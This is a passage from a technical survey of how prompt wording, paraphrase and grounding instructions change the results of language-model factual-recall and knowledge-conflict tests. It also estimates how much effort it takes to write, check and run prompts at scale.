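Overall accuracy rose in six of the seven models, mostly because they attempted more questions. For every 100 questions, GPT-3.5 gave about three more right answers and 29 more wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

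GPT-4.1 did better, gaining 2.4 points with hardly any extra wrong answers. This still closed only a small part of the 11-point gap between its original accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording. A useful control would be a prompt that encourages the model to answer more often, without any paraphrasing.

### Wording effects and sampling noise

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording adds to this variation in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a follow-up by the same group. They gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. They used 150 questions from SimpleQA, 102 from TruthfulQA and 150 from GSM8K.

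In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings of a question disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got about 1% of questions right. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement was 6.6% for the same wording and 17.2% across different wordings.

The gap between those two figures has a simple meaning. Suppose the model has probability pᵢ of answering correctly in wording i and pⱼ in wording j. Then:

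disagreement between wordings = pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) + pⱼ(1 − pᵢ)

disagreement within a wording, averaged over the two = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

difference = (pᵢ − pⱼ)²

For Qwen-3 8B the difference is 0.106. Its square root is about 0.33, so the model's chance of a right answer differs between two wordings of the same question by a root-mean-square average of about 33 percentage points. A minority of questions with very large gaps could account for most of this average.

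Even with greedy decoding, repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases because of small variations in how the computers did the calculations. With different wordings, the figure was as high as 16.4%. Researchers who test each wording once should therefore rerun a sample of identical prompts and report how often the results change.

Faghih and colleagues also ran more than 20 models on six benchmarks. For the median model, the result depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions and 37% of MMLU questions, but only 6% of SimpleQA questions. The SimpleQA figure is low mainly because most models get nearly all of its questions wrong.

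Two models with the same mean accuracy can differ a lot in reliability. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU. But LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points ahead when an answer had to be right in all five wordings, and 9.3 points behind when it had to be right in only one.

### Which models the evidence covers

The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5.4 mini, which Faghih and colleagues included in their October 2026 paper. None of the studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026. Most of the detailed figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

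The best evidence on a stronger model comes from Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, who tested GPT-5. They trained a small model to write difficult paraphrases, rewarding it when a model judge said that the meaning was unchanged and a question-answering model still got the answer wrong. They then tested other models only on questions that each had answered correctly in the original wording:

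| Model and dataset | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQuestions | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5, SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5, PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5, TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Paraphrasing changed GPT-5's answers much less often than those of the small Qwen model, which had also served as the target during training. The paraphrases were designed to cause errors, so these results don't estimate how often ordinary rewording causes them. The paraphrasing model had also learned to produce paraphrases that a judge would accept, so some may have changed the meaning in ways the judge missed. And because the test starts from correct answers, it can't detect paraphrases that turn a wrong answer into a right one.

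### Does one success show that the model knows the fact?

When a model answers a question correctly in one wording but not in another, it may hold the fact but retrieve it unreliably, or it may have made a lucky guess. How often it answers correctly helps distinguish these explanations.

GPT-4.1 missed about 62% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording. It answered 20.4% of the missed questions correctly in at least one other wording, but correct answers were the most common result for only 7.2%. For LLaMA-3 8B, the corresponding figures were 3.8% and 0.5%. A model that names an obscure person correctly in most wordings very probably holds the fact. A single success among many failures is weaker evidence, because it may be an informed guess.

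Calderon and colleagues also had their models reason before answering, which reduced the share of facts the strongest models failed to recall from 26–34% to 11–12%. The models could not look anything up, so the extra correct answers had to come from their weights, although reasoning can also improve a guess.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for instance, the cue might be "Can", for Canberra. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

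Supplying the correct first token gives away part of the answer, so an error corrected this way doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. The models continued more confidently after the correct tokens, which suggests that the models had some information about the answer. However, they rarely produced the correct first token without help.

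Training results support a similar conclusion. Yu, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases, then tested it on SimpleQuestions with new paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. The model mostly became more reliable on questions it could already answer sometimes. Some of the correct answers it lost may have been guesses, but training may also have made a few weakly stored facts harder to recall.

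A test designer can use decoys to estimate the effect of luck. For each question, the designer picks in advance a wrong answer that would seem as plausible as the right one to someone who didn't know the fact, such as another city of similar size in the same country. The designer then counts how many questions get the right answer under at least one wording, and how many get the decoy. If the model gives the right answer for 20% of the questions it originally missed and the decoy for 5%, guessing probably explains about 5 of the 20 points. The decoys have to be well matched, because a model would rarely guess an implausible one, and its lucky right answers would then be mistaken for knowledge.

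## How much wording changes the results of knowledge-conflict tests

A knowledge-conflict prompt contains at least a text that contradicts the model's memorised knowledge and a question about the same fact. Some also include an instruction about which source to use. Researchers have reworded all three parts, and rewording the question alone has moved one model's memorisation rate from 0% to 95%.

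### The question

Yu and colleagues used a single template for their whole study of capitals and warned that their results might not hold for other templates or relations. One of their own experiments supports this warning. In Pythia-1.4B, they found an attention head that pushed the model towards the memorised capital. Multiplying the head's signal by −0.7 raised in-context answers from 26% to 86% of all prompts and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. When they made the same change on prompts about other relations, such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by", in-context answers became less common and the model gave more invalid answers. Both the relation and the template had changed, so either could explain the failure.

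Fouilhé and colleagues tested the wording directly. They kept the false statement fixed and followed it with one of five question templates:

| Template | Text after "The capital of Poland is London." |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: |
| Bare sentence | The capital of Poland is |
| Possessive | Poland's capital is |
| Learned | I learned that the capital of Poland is |
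| Of course | Of course, the capital of Poland is |

Each template was tested on 31 models, with 2,000 prompts for every combination of model and template. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer to 0% of the prompts in question-and-answer form, 71% with the bare sentence and 95% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2% in question-and-answer form to 95% with "Of course". Depending on the template, a researcher who used only one would conclude that Qwen3-14B always drops its memorised answer when a text contradicts it, or that it almost never does.

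Chance can't explain gaps this large, since the sampling error with 2,000 independent prompts is about 1 point at most. The choice of scoring rule and prompts probably explains little either. In a larger run with the question-and-answer template, the researchers searched generated answers for the two cities, and Qwen3-32B averaged about 12% memorised answers instead of 2%, a difference that is small next to 93 points.

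The result for the bare sentence is the most important of these because the bare sentence adds no attitude, whereas "Of course" and "I learned that" may change what the prompt implies. The bare sentence still raised memorised answers by 71 points, even though it repeats the false statement word for word up to the name of the city, which should make "London" easy for a model to copy.

One possible explanation is that a statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, where the answer comes from the text. Someone who has just written that the capital is London, by contrast, has little reason to repeat the sentence except to correct it. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test this explanation and say it is unclear which features of language cause the differences.

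Loaded phrases also appear in published tests. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) studies recall with the prompt "As we all know, the capital of X is". "As we all know" may do little harm in a plain recall test, but after a false statement it could have the same effect as "Of course".

These are the gaps between each model's highest and lowest memorisation rates over the five templates:

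| Models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.6 to 16.4, depending on size |
| Pythia | 22.6 (160M) to 89.8 (12B) |
| Qwen3-Base | up to 91.5 (8B) |
| Qwen3, further trained | up to 95.0 (14B) |
| Ministral-3 Base | up to 81.3 (8B) |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | up to 67.4 (3B) |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | up to 82.4 (14B) |

The abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect, but that figure probably comes from an earlier round of tests on Pythia alone. The small gaps for GPT-2 are weak evidence of robustness, because a model that recalls few capitals can't give many memorised answers under any template.

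The study covered only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and its template test used only capitals. The chart of all 31 models shows each model's largest gap, so it doesn't separate the effect of neutral rewording from that of "Of course". The researchers also gave every model raw text without the formatting that marks a user's turn in a chat. This kept the input identical for base models and further-trained ones, but people normally use the further-trained ones with that formatting, so the results don't show how much the same rewording would affect a chatbot.

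### Which of the original findings survived

Yu and colleagues found that larger models gave more memorised answers. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed this as a general tendency. For capitals, the rank correlation between size and memorisation rate was 0.48 over all 31 models. For four of the five other relations they tested, such as book authors, the correlation was about 0.8.

The trend is uneven within families, however. In the new results, the largest Pythia model from the original study, with 2.8 billion parameters, had the family's highest rate of memorised answers on capitals, at about 64%. The rate was 34% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 44% for the 12-billion-parameter one.

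Models also relied more on memory for countries that appear often in training data. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated this from how often each country is mentioned in general English text, and found a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-2.8B, for example, gave memorised answers to 18% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 80% of those about the most-mentioned tenth.

The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that general English is a poor guide to these models' training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that the question-and-answer template produced only about 1% memorised answers, which left almost nothing for frequency to affect. But this can't fully explain the result, because the base version of the same model gave 28% memorised answers and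 also showed no frequency effect. Repeating the analysis with the bare sentence would help to settle the question.

The same doubt applies to a new finding about further training. On capitals, further training lowered the memorisation rate of the Qwen3 models by 10 points on average and raised that of the Ministral-3 Instruct models by 41. These figures all come from the question-and-answer template. In most of these models, changing the template moves the rate by more than further training did, so another template might give a different result.

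The findings about attention heads have held up least well. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work by Li, Chen and Tong, who found that heads can switch between promoting memory and promoting context when the conflict changes slightly.

### The contradicting text

Fouilhé and colleagues compared one-line false statements, which give no detail or reasons, with fluent passages of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claims. They tested 31 models on 2,146 prompts each, covering six relations. The passages raised the share of answers taken from the context in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

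Replacing the short statement with the passage also changed how the models compared. Qwen3-Base-8B gave in-context answers 39% of the time with the short statement, the lowest rate of any model, and 97% with the passage, which no model exceeded. With the passage, 27 of the 31 models reached at least 90%, so a test that used only such passages could hardly distinguish between them.

To separate the effect of a passage's length from that of its content, the researchers put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered them by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Extra length can have a large effect in either direction, whereas the supporting passages worked the same way in every model.

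The researchers ran three further checks on Pythia models only:

- **Position.** With the biology text first and the false statement directly before the question, Pythia-2.8B's in-context answers dropped from 93% to 41%. One would expect the most recent statement to have the most influence.
- **Repetition.** Writing the false statement twice was enough to bring every model to between 85% and 97% in-context answers.
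- **Negation.** When the statement read "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-12B's preference for the in-context city fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model, Pythia-160M, chose that city 97% of the time, about as often as without the "not".

The negated statement is a useful control. A model that answers "London" whether the text affirms or denies that London is the capital is probably copying the only city in the text, so its in-context answers don't show that it followed the text. This also casts doubt on the result with the biology filler, where Pythia-2.8B still preferred the in-context city on 64% of the prompts that denied it was the capital.

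### Measuring persuasion over many contexts

A memorisation rate summarises a whole set of prompts in one number. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed separate scores for the supplied text and for the entity in the question. Let q be a question about one entity, c a context placed before it, and a a possible answer. The persuasion score of the context is:

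persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 if the context changes nothing. Suppose a model gives Warsaw 90% and London 10% without any context, and a false statement changes this to 30% and 70%. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. A true statement that raised Warsaw to 99% would score 0.07. Because the score measures only how much the answer probabilities changed, a high value does not necessarily mean that the model adopted the context's answer.

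The susceptibility score of an entity is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Du and colleagues computed both scores for six Pythia models on 122 relations, with 100 entities and 600 contexts per relation. Half of the entities were real and half were invented. A third of the contexts were plain statements, a third began with a word such as "Definitely", and a third were negated. Each relation had two open questions and two yes-or-no questions.

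Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive than the others for at least 95% of the open questions. The word "definitely" made contexts more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones. Negation changed the persuasion score for most questions in Pythia-6.9B, but whether the score rose or fell depended on the relation. Testing several relations is therefore useful, because a strong effect found for capitals might reverse for another kind of fact.

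In the same model, invented entities were significantly more susceptible than real ones for 73 of the 122 open questions. This supports the idea that context is less likely to override facts that appeared often in a model's training data. However, each entity appeared in only six of the 600 contexts, so its susceptibility score mostly reflects the effect of statements about other entities rather than how easily a direct contradiction would sway the model. Measuring the effect of contradiction would require averaging only over contexts that contradict the fact in question.

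Averaging over contexts doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording. Du and colleagues describe their scores as robust to paraphrase, which was true of the yes-or-no questions, but the scores varied strongly between the two open forms, "Q: What is the capital of Slovenia? A:" and "The capital of Slovenia is". They attribute the difference to the unfinished sentence, which allows more kinds of continuation. These are the same two forms that gave 0% and 71% for Qwen3-14B, so the problem appeared in two studies with different measures.

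### Recent models and more realistic documents

The evidence on stronger models is more about the contradicting text than the question. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. It started with 86 exam questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model then wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer.

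In a multiple-choice test, the five models usually chose the document's answer, both with these documents and with an older set, ConflictQA. On FaithEval, a benchmark whose texts openly contradict common knowledge, they mostly gave their memorised answers. The same models can therefore appear to favour either the document or their memorised answers, depending on how believable the false text is. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict, and those were much more likely to give the memorised answer.

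Luo and colleagues also wrote each document in three styles, as a social-media post, an encyclopedia article and a scientific article, and placed it in a realistic request, such as one to draft a leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 complied less as the document became more formal, while the other models mostly complied with every style. The formal documents also contained more invented detail, which gave a model more to object to, so tone alone doesn't explain the difference.

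Plausibility had a more general effect. Models pointed out the conflict almost every time when the document was very implausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was very plausible. The tested models also supplied the plausibility ratings, so the result partly shows that models point out conflicts in text they already rate as implausible. Conflict tests should still report how plausible their false texts are, ideally with ratings from people.

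### Opinion questions and early instructions

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, looked for prompt wordings, including grounding instructions, that would make models answer more reliably from the supplied text. They replaced the correct answer in each passage with a false one, and kept only questions the model could answer correctly without a passage. Their most effective single change attributed the passage to a narrator. The prompt began "Bob said", quoted the passage, and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

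The main model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that was among OpenAI's strongest at the time. These are its results on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches. The memorisation ratio here counts only answers that contained either the memorised or the in-context answer:

| Prompt | In-context answers | Memorised answers | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
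| Passage and question only | 59.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| "based on the given text" added | 71.9% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Instruction to read the passage | 74.2% | 16.0% | 17.7% |
| Bob's opinion | 79.4% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 79.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% |

The paper's introduction reports a larger drop in the ratio, from 35.2% to 3.0%, but that drop also required worked examples with false passages. Those examples alone lowered the ratio to 7.0%. Worked examples with true passages raised it to 53.3%, perhaps because a model can answer them correctly without reading the passage.

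Zhou and colleagues offered these prompts as a way to make models more faithful to a text, and they do. On the original, true passages, the opinion prompt hardly changed the share of correct answers (91.3%, against 92.1%). The results need more careful interpretation as evidence about sensitivity to wording, because "What is the capital of Poland?" and "What is the capital of Poland in Bob's opinion?" are different questions. If Bob has said London, "London" is the only right answer to the second, whatever the model has memorised.

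The study also helps explain a disagreement about model size. Among the questions that each model could answer unaided, larger models had lower memorisation ratios, the opposite of the trend in the capitals study. When Zhou and colleagues included the questions that a model couldn't answer unaided, larger models had higher ratios, because they had memorised more of the answers. Researchers who claim that larger models "rely more on memory" therefore need to state whether they excluded those questions.

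### A false finding from unmatched prompts

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) describes how a grounding instruction led to a false result in his own work. He put 125 questions whose answers are in Wikidata to six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To see whether supplying facts helped, he compared prompts containing 50 fact triples from around the question's subject with prompts containing none.

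Canedo scored answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. The prompt with facts told the model to answer using only those facts, while the prompt without facts asked it to answer to the best of its knowledge. Supplying facts appeared to raise scores on questions that took one or two steps of reasoning and lower them on questions that took three or four. Canedo at first concluded that facts written out as text interfere with longer reasoning.

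The comparison had changed two things at once. To separate them, he ran the prompt without facts again, this time with the grounding instruction and a note that no facts were available. The average score without facts was 0.299 with the plain request and 0.035 with the grounding instruction. A reworded version of the instruction gave 0.019. (Parts of the paper attribute the 0.299 to a "permissive" prompt that invites the model to combine the facts with its own knowledge. Other parts make clear that it came from the plain request, and that Canedo never ran the permissive prompt without facts.)

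A model that is allowed to use only the supplied facts should decline to answer when it receives none, so a score of 0.035 does not mean the model failed. The mistake was comparing a model that was not allowed to use its memory with one that was.

This table shows how the false finding arose. The plain-request scores for one to three steps are calculated from the differences that Canedo reports:

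| Steps | Facts, with instruction | No facts, with instruction | No facts, plain request | Apparent effect of facts | Effect with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.17 | +0.65 | +0.81 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 | +0.52 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.39 | −0.08 | +0.27 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.55 | −0.34 | +0.15 |

The two effects combine as follows:

apparent effect of facts = effect of facts under the instruction − loss that the instruction causes when there are no facts

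For questions with four steps, this is 0.15 − 0.48, or about −0.34 when calculated from the unrounded values. The models already knew many of these answers, so forbidding them to use memory hurt their results more than the facts helped.

Canedo retracted the finding and recommends matched prompts, in which both conditions use the same instruction and differ only in the facts supplied. With matched prompts, the facts helped at one, two and three steps. The result for four steps is inconclusive because it is based on only 12 questions.

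Matching the prompts fixes the comparison, but what it measures still depends on the instruction they share. With the grounding instruction in both conditions, the test measures how much the facts help a model that has been told not to use its memory. With a permissive instruction in both, it would measure how much the facts add to what the model already knows, which developers often want to know. When Canedo compared permissive prompts that included facts with the plain request without them, the facts still appeared to hurt performance at four steps (0.425 with facts, 0.545 without). Those prompts also differed in their instructions, so it remains unclear how much the facts add.

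The apparent effect of longer reasoning is also uncertain because all the questions with one or two steps came from one benchmark and all those with three or four came from another. Among the three- and four-step questions, only 16 of 43 sets of facts contained the complete answer, so a model that followed the grounding instruction could not have fully answered the other 27.

### Why the cost of the instruction is still unknown

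For someone building a system that looks up facts, the practical question is what a grounding instruction costs when the facts are correct. Canedo tried to measure this too:

| Facts supplied | Grounding prompt (F1) | Permissive prompt (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | not run |

In the first row, the score is about 0.05 lower with the instruction, but the prompts' different format requirements may have contributed to this difference. The grounding prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:" and a list of evidence, while the permissive prompt allowed any format. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and used a backup rule for free text when it found none. When the prompt contained correct facts, only responses to the permissive prompt needed the backup rule.

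With the backup rule, the grounding prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one. Without the rule, it scored 0.039 higher on the same responses. Both differences were statistically significant, so collecting more responses would not resolve the contradiction. Canedo concludes that his setup can't measure how much the grounding prompt lowers scores, and reports no estimate.

A valid test would request the same answer format in both prompts and check that the scoring rule is equally accurate for both sets of responses. It should also vary the grounding sentence and the request for evidence separately, because listing evidence can change the answer.

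### The same conflict under different tasks

Changing the instruction can also change which answer is correct. *Task Matters* kept the conflicting knowledge fixed and varied the task. In one task, the model had to copy a sentence from a passage. In another, it had to answer only from the passage, and in a third, it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. In two more, it had to report both sides of a disagreement.

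These are the results for Mistral-7B on the first three. The copying scores are F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction with reasons | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence | 76.7 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Answer from the passage | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
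| Answer from memory | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |

Contradiction did not reduce performance when the model only had to copy, but it greatly reduced performance when the model had to choose between sources. Adding reasons for the false claim helped when the model was supposed to answer from the passage and hurt when it was supposed to answer from memory. A study that used only one of these tasks could therefore find that supporting reasons improve performance or that they reduce it, depending on the task.

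GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, had the same difficulty. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with its memory. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% if the passage contained a plausible false claim and to 71.8% if the false claim was implausible. The questions were multiple-choice, and each model had its own set, based on its apparent beliefs, so the figures for different models aren't directly comparable.

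The researchers also varied how forcefully the instruction was worded, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". With the stronger wording, Mistral-7B's average score rose from 45.7 to 49.5, but OLMo2-7B's dropped from 45.2 to 30.8. They conclude that the wording changes the absolute scores but not the pattern across tasks and passages.

When Mistral-7B had to answer from the passage, it did better with plausible contradictions than with agreeing passages at all three instruction strengths. In the main experiment, however, it had done much better with agreeing passages.

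### Obedience and instability

One could object to counting such results as prompt sensitivity, because an instruction is supposed to change the answer. If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, a model should answer "London" when told to use only the text and "Warsaw" when told to use only its own knowledge. A model that followed both instructions perfectly would have a memorisation rate of 0% under the first and 100% under the second, while an unchanged rate would mean that the instructions had no effect.

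The objection is right about instructions that ask for different things, but it doesn't excuse differences between instructions that ask for the same thing. A designer can measure both by writing several wordings of each instruction. These are invented memorisation rates over all prompts:

| Instruction | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the supplied text | 4% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
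| Use only your own knowledge | 93% | 58% | 89% | 80% |

The 75-point difference between the means shows how far the model follows instructions. The 35-point spread in the second row is unwanted sensitivity, because all three wordings mean the same thing. Canedo's results without facts fit the desirable pattern, because replacing the plain request with a grounding instruction changed the score by 0.264, while rewording the grounding instruction changed it by 0.016.

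GPT-5.2's 33.7% reflects a different problem. The instruction was clear and the model usually failed to follow it, so the result shows noncompliance even if no rewording would change the figure. OLMo2-7B's lower score under the strongest wording is harder to classify. "Try to answer based on" arguably leaves the model some freedom, but the neutral wording, "based only on", sets the same requirement as the strongest wording, and the model scored almost 14 points higher with it.

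The five question templates of Fouilhé and colleagues contain no instructions, so instruction-following can't explain their effect on the memorisation rate. The prompt may well be ambiguous, with each template suggesting a different task. If so, a rate of 0% or 71% reflects how the model interpreted the task rather than a stable preference for text or memory.

The results of Zhou and colleagues give some support to this explanation, since the form of the question mattered much less once the prompt specified which source to use. Asking for Bob's opinion instead of asking the ordinary question lowered the memorisation ratio by 24 points without an instruction, but by only 9 with an instruction to read the passage. In Llama-2-7B, the effect shrank from 28 points to 5. However, both models are old, and the opinion question is itself a kind of instruction.

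A more direct test would run the five templates with and without a clear grounding instruction. If the instruction reduced Qwen3-14B's 95-point gap to a few points, ambiguity would be the main cause. If most of the gap remained, the wording of the question would be overriding an explicit instruction, which would be a more serious fault in the model.

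## Why writing prompts case by case does not scale

Running five question templates with and without a grounding instruction takes little work for one relation. But a probe suite may cover hundreds of relations, and each added wording, instruction or model multiplies the work. Someone has to write the prompts, check them, run them and compare results from different prompts, and the work for each of these four tasks grows at a different rate.

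### Writing

Writing case by case can mean a separate prompt for every fact, a separate template for every relation, or a separate version for every model. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, took their facts from two public databases, DBP100k and YAGO310. DBP100k has 697,572 facts but only 470 relations, so one template serves about 1,500 facts on average. These estimates use its figures and assume ten minutes for each prompt or template, six to write it and four to check it:

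| Design | Texts to write | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One template per relation | 470 | 78 |
| Five templates per relation | 2,350 | 392 |
| 30 conflict prompts per relation | 14,100 | 2,350 |
| Five templates per relation, tuned separately for 31 models | 72,850 | 12,142 |
| One prompt per fact | 697,572 | 116,262 |

Five templates per relation would take one person about ten weeks, while a prompt for every fact would take about 65 years.

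The 30 conflict prompts combine five question forms, three ways of stating the false claim and two instructions. A designer can save time by writing the parts separately. Eight parts for each relation and two instructions shared by all relations make 3,762 texts, which take 627 hours to write. But someone still has to read the combinations, because "Of course, the capital of Poland is" looks harmless alone but not after a sentence that names London. Reading them at one minute each adds 235 hours.

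### Checking

A template can look right and still not express the relation. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reused templates from a filtered version of LAMA, but found that some only partly expressed the relation as Wikidata defines it, and replaced them with new ones. The new templates can have the same problem. For place of death, the paper offers "[X] spent the last years of life in [Y]" as equivalent, but Franklin Roosevelt spent his last years mainly in Washington and died in Warm Springs, Georgia.

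Other faults appear only once the gaps are filled. "[X] is a type of [Y]" works for spaniels and dogs, but Sharma and colleagues also list "Biddeford is a type of city" and "Local Government Act 2000 is the name of a leader from Folkestone and Hythe". In their yes-or-no test, a model that sensibly rejected that last sentence would count as not knowing the fact. The fault may lie in the database rather than the template, but a designer would have to read the filled sentence to notice it in either case. Reading ten filled sentences for each of 2,350 templates means reading 23,500 sentences.

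Each new language needs a qualified reader to check its prompts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how well facts a model had learned in English carried over to Persian. Machine-translated templates often contain errors of grammar and meaning, so a native speaker wrote and reviewed 100 Persian templates, five for each of 20 relations. Doing the same for 470 relations in ten languages would take 23,500 templates and about 3,900 hours.

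### Running

The template comparison by Fouilhé and colleagues covered one relation, with 2,000 prompts for each pairing of five templates and 31 models, or 310,000 prompts in total. Extending the same design to all 30 conflict combinations and 470 relations would take 28.2 million prompts per model and 874 million in total.

Making 28.2 million calls could be cheap or prohibitively expensive, depending on the model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) paid $0.071 per 1,000 calls for GPT-4o Mini and $9.163 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At those rates, the calls would cost about $2,000 with GPT-4o Mini and $258,000 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The $2,000 estimate is probably too high, because chess prompts are longer than most factual questions. Most of the cost of Gemini 3.5 Flash came from the roughly 940 tokens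 it produced per call, so a test that allowed only short answers without reasoning would cost much less.

Researchers who run open models themselves need a lot of computing time to test many prompts. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) needed 17 to 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor, depending on the dataset, to run all their models on ten templates. Their scheme allowed at least 168 templates per dataset, so running them all would have taken 12 days or more for a single experimental condition.

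Most researchers therefore test a sample. Sharma and colleagues used 0.1% of the facts in their main tests, partly to save on model calls. For DBP100k, that is about 700 facts, or one and a half per relation. A sample that small can support an overall score, but it can't show which relations a model knows well. Sampling also saves little writing, because a relation needs a template even if the sample contains only one of its facts.

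### When a tuned prompt meets another model

The estimate of 12,142 hours assumes that a designer adapts every template to every model. Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction*, argue that people who tune prompts by hand have to repeat the work when they switch to another model, another size of the same model or a newer version. Whether they are right depends on how well a prompt tuned for one model works on another.

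Voronov and colleagues tested whether the same templates work best for different models, using 19 models and 30 templates on four classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic. For each pair of models, they listed the ten best templates for each model and divided the number of templates in both lists by the number in at least one. Identical lists would score 1, and random ones about 0.2. Only a few pairs scored above 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates, and the lists often differed even between models from the same family.

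This test is strict, since a template that slips from tenth to eleventh place fails even if its accuracy hardly changes. But other work also finds weak agreement. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' rankings of the same prompts had a Kendall's W of 0.238, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

A prompt tuned for one model may still be useful on another without being the best available. Lesort and colleagues used programs to search for better prompts, then tried the best prompt from each of seven models on the others. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two changed nothing. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite helped its own model more than any other tuned prompt did, but it lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. The prompt tuned for Jev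 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised accuracy on all seven others. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, compared with 16.3% under the best method that tuned prompts for DeepSeek itself.

Results on other tasks are similarly mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports tests with 11 models that had to judge whether one text follows from another. Using a prompt tuned for a different model changed accuracy by −1.4 points on average. About 90% of individual answers stayed the same as with the untuned prompt.
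- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the prompt the researchers had started from.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes successful transfer as the usual result for prompts with shortened worked examples. One prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B, however, failed on all five other models.

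None of these studies tested factual recall, so they don't show how often a capital-city template would need retuning. But they show that a designer can't tune a template on one model and assume it works equally well on the others. For a knowledge test, running several untuned templates on every model is usually better than retuning one for each. This takes more compute, but it avoids most of the prompt writing and tests every model on the same prompts.

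### Comparing results from different prompts

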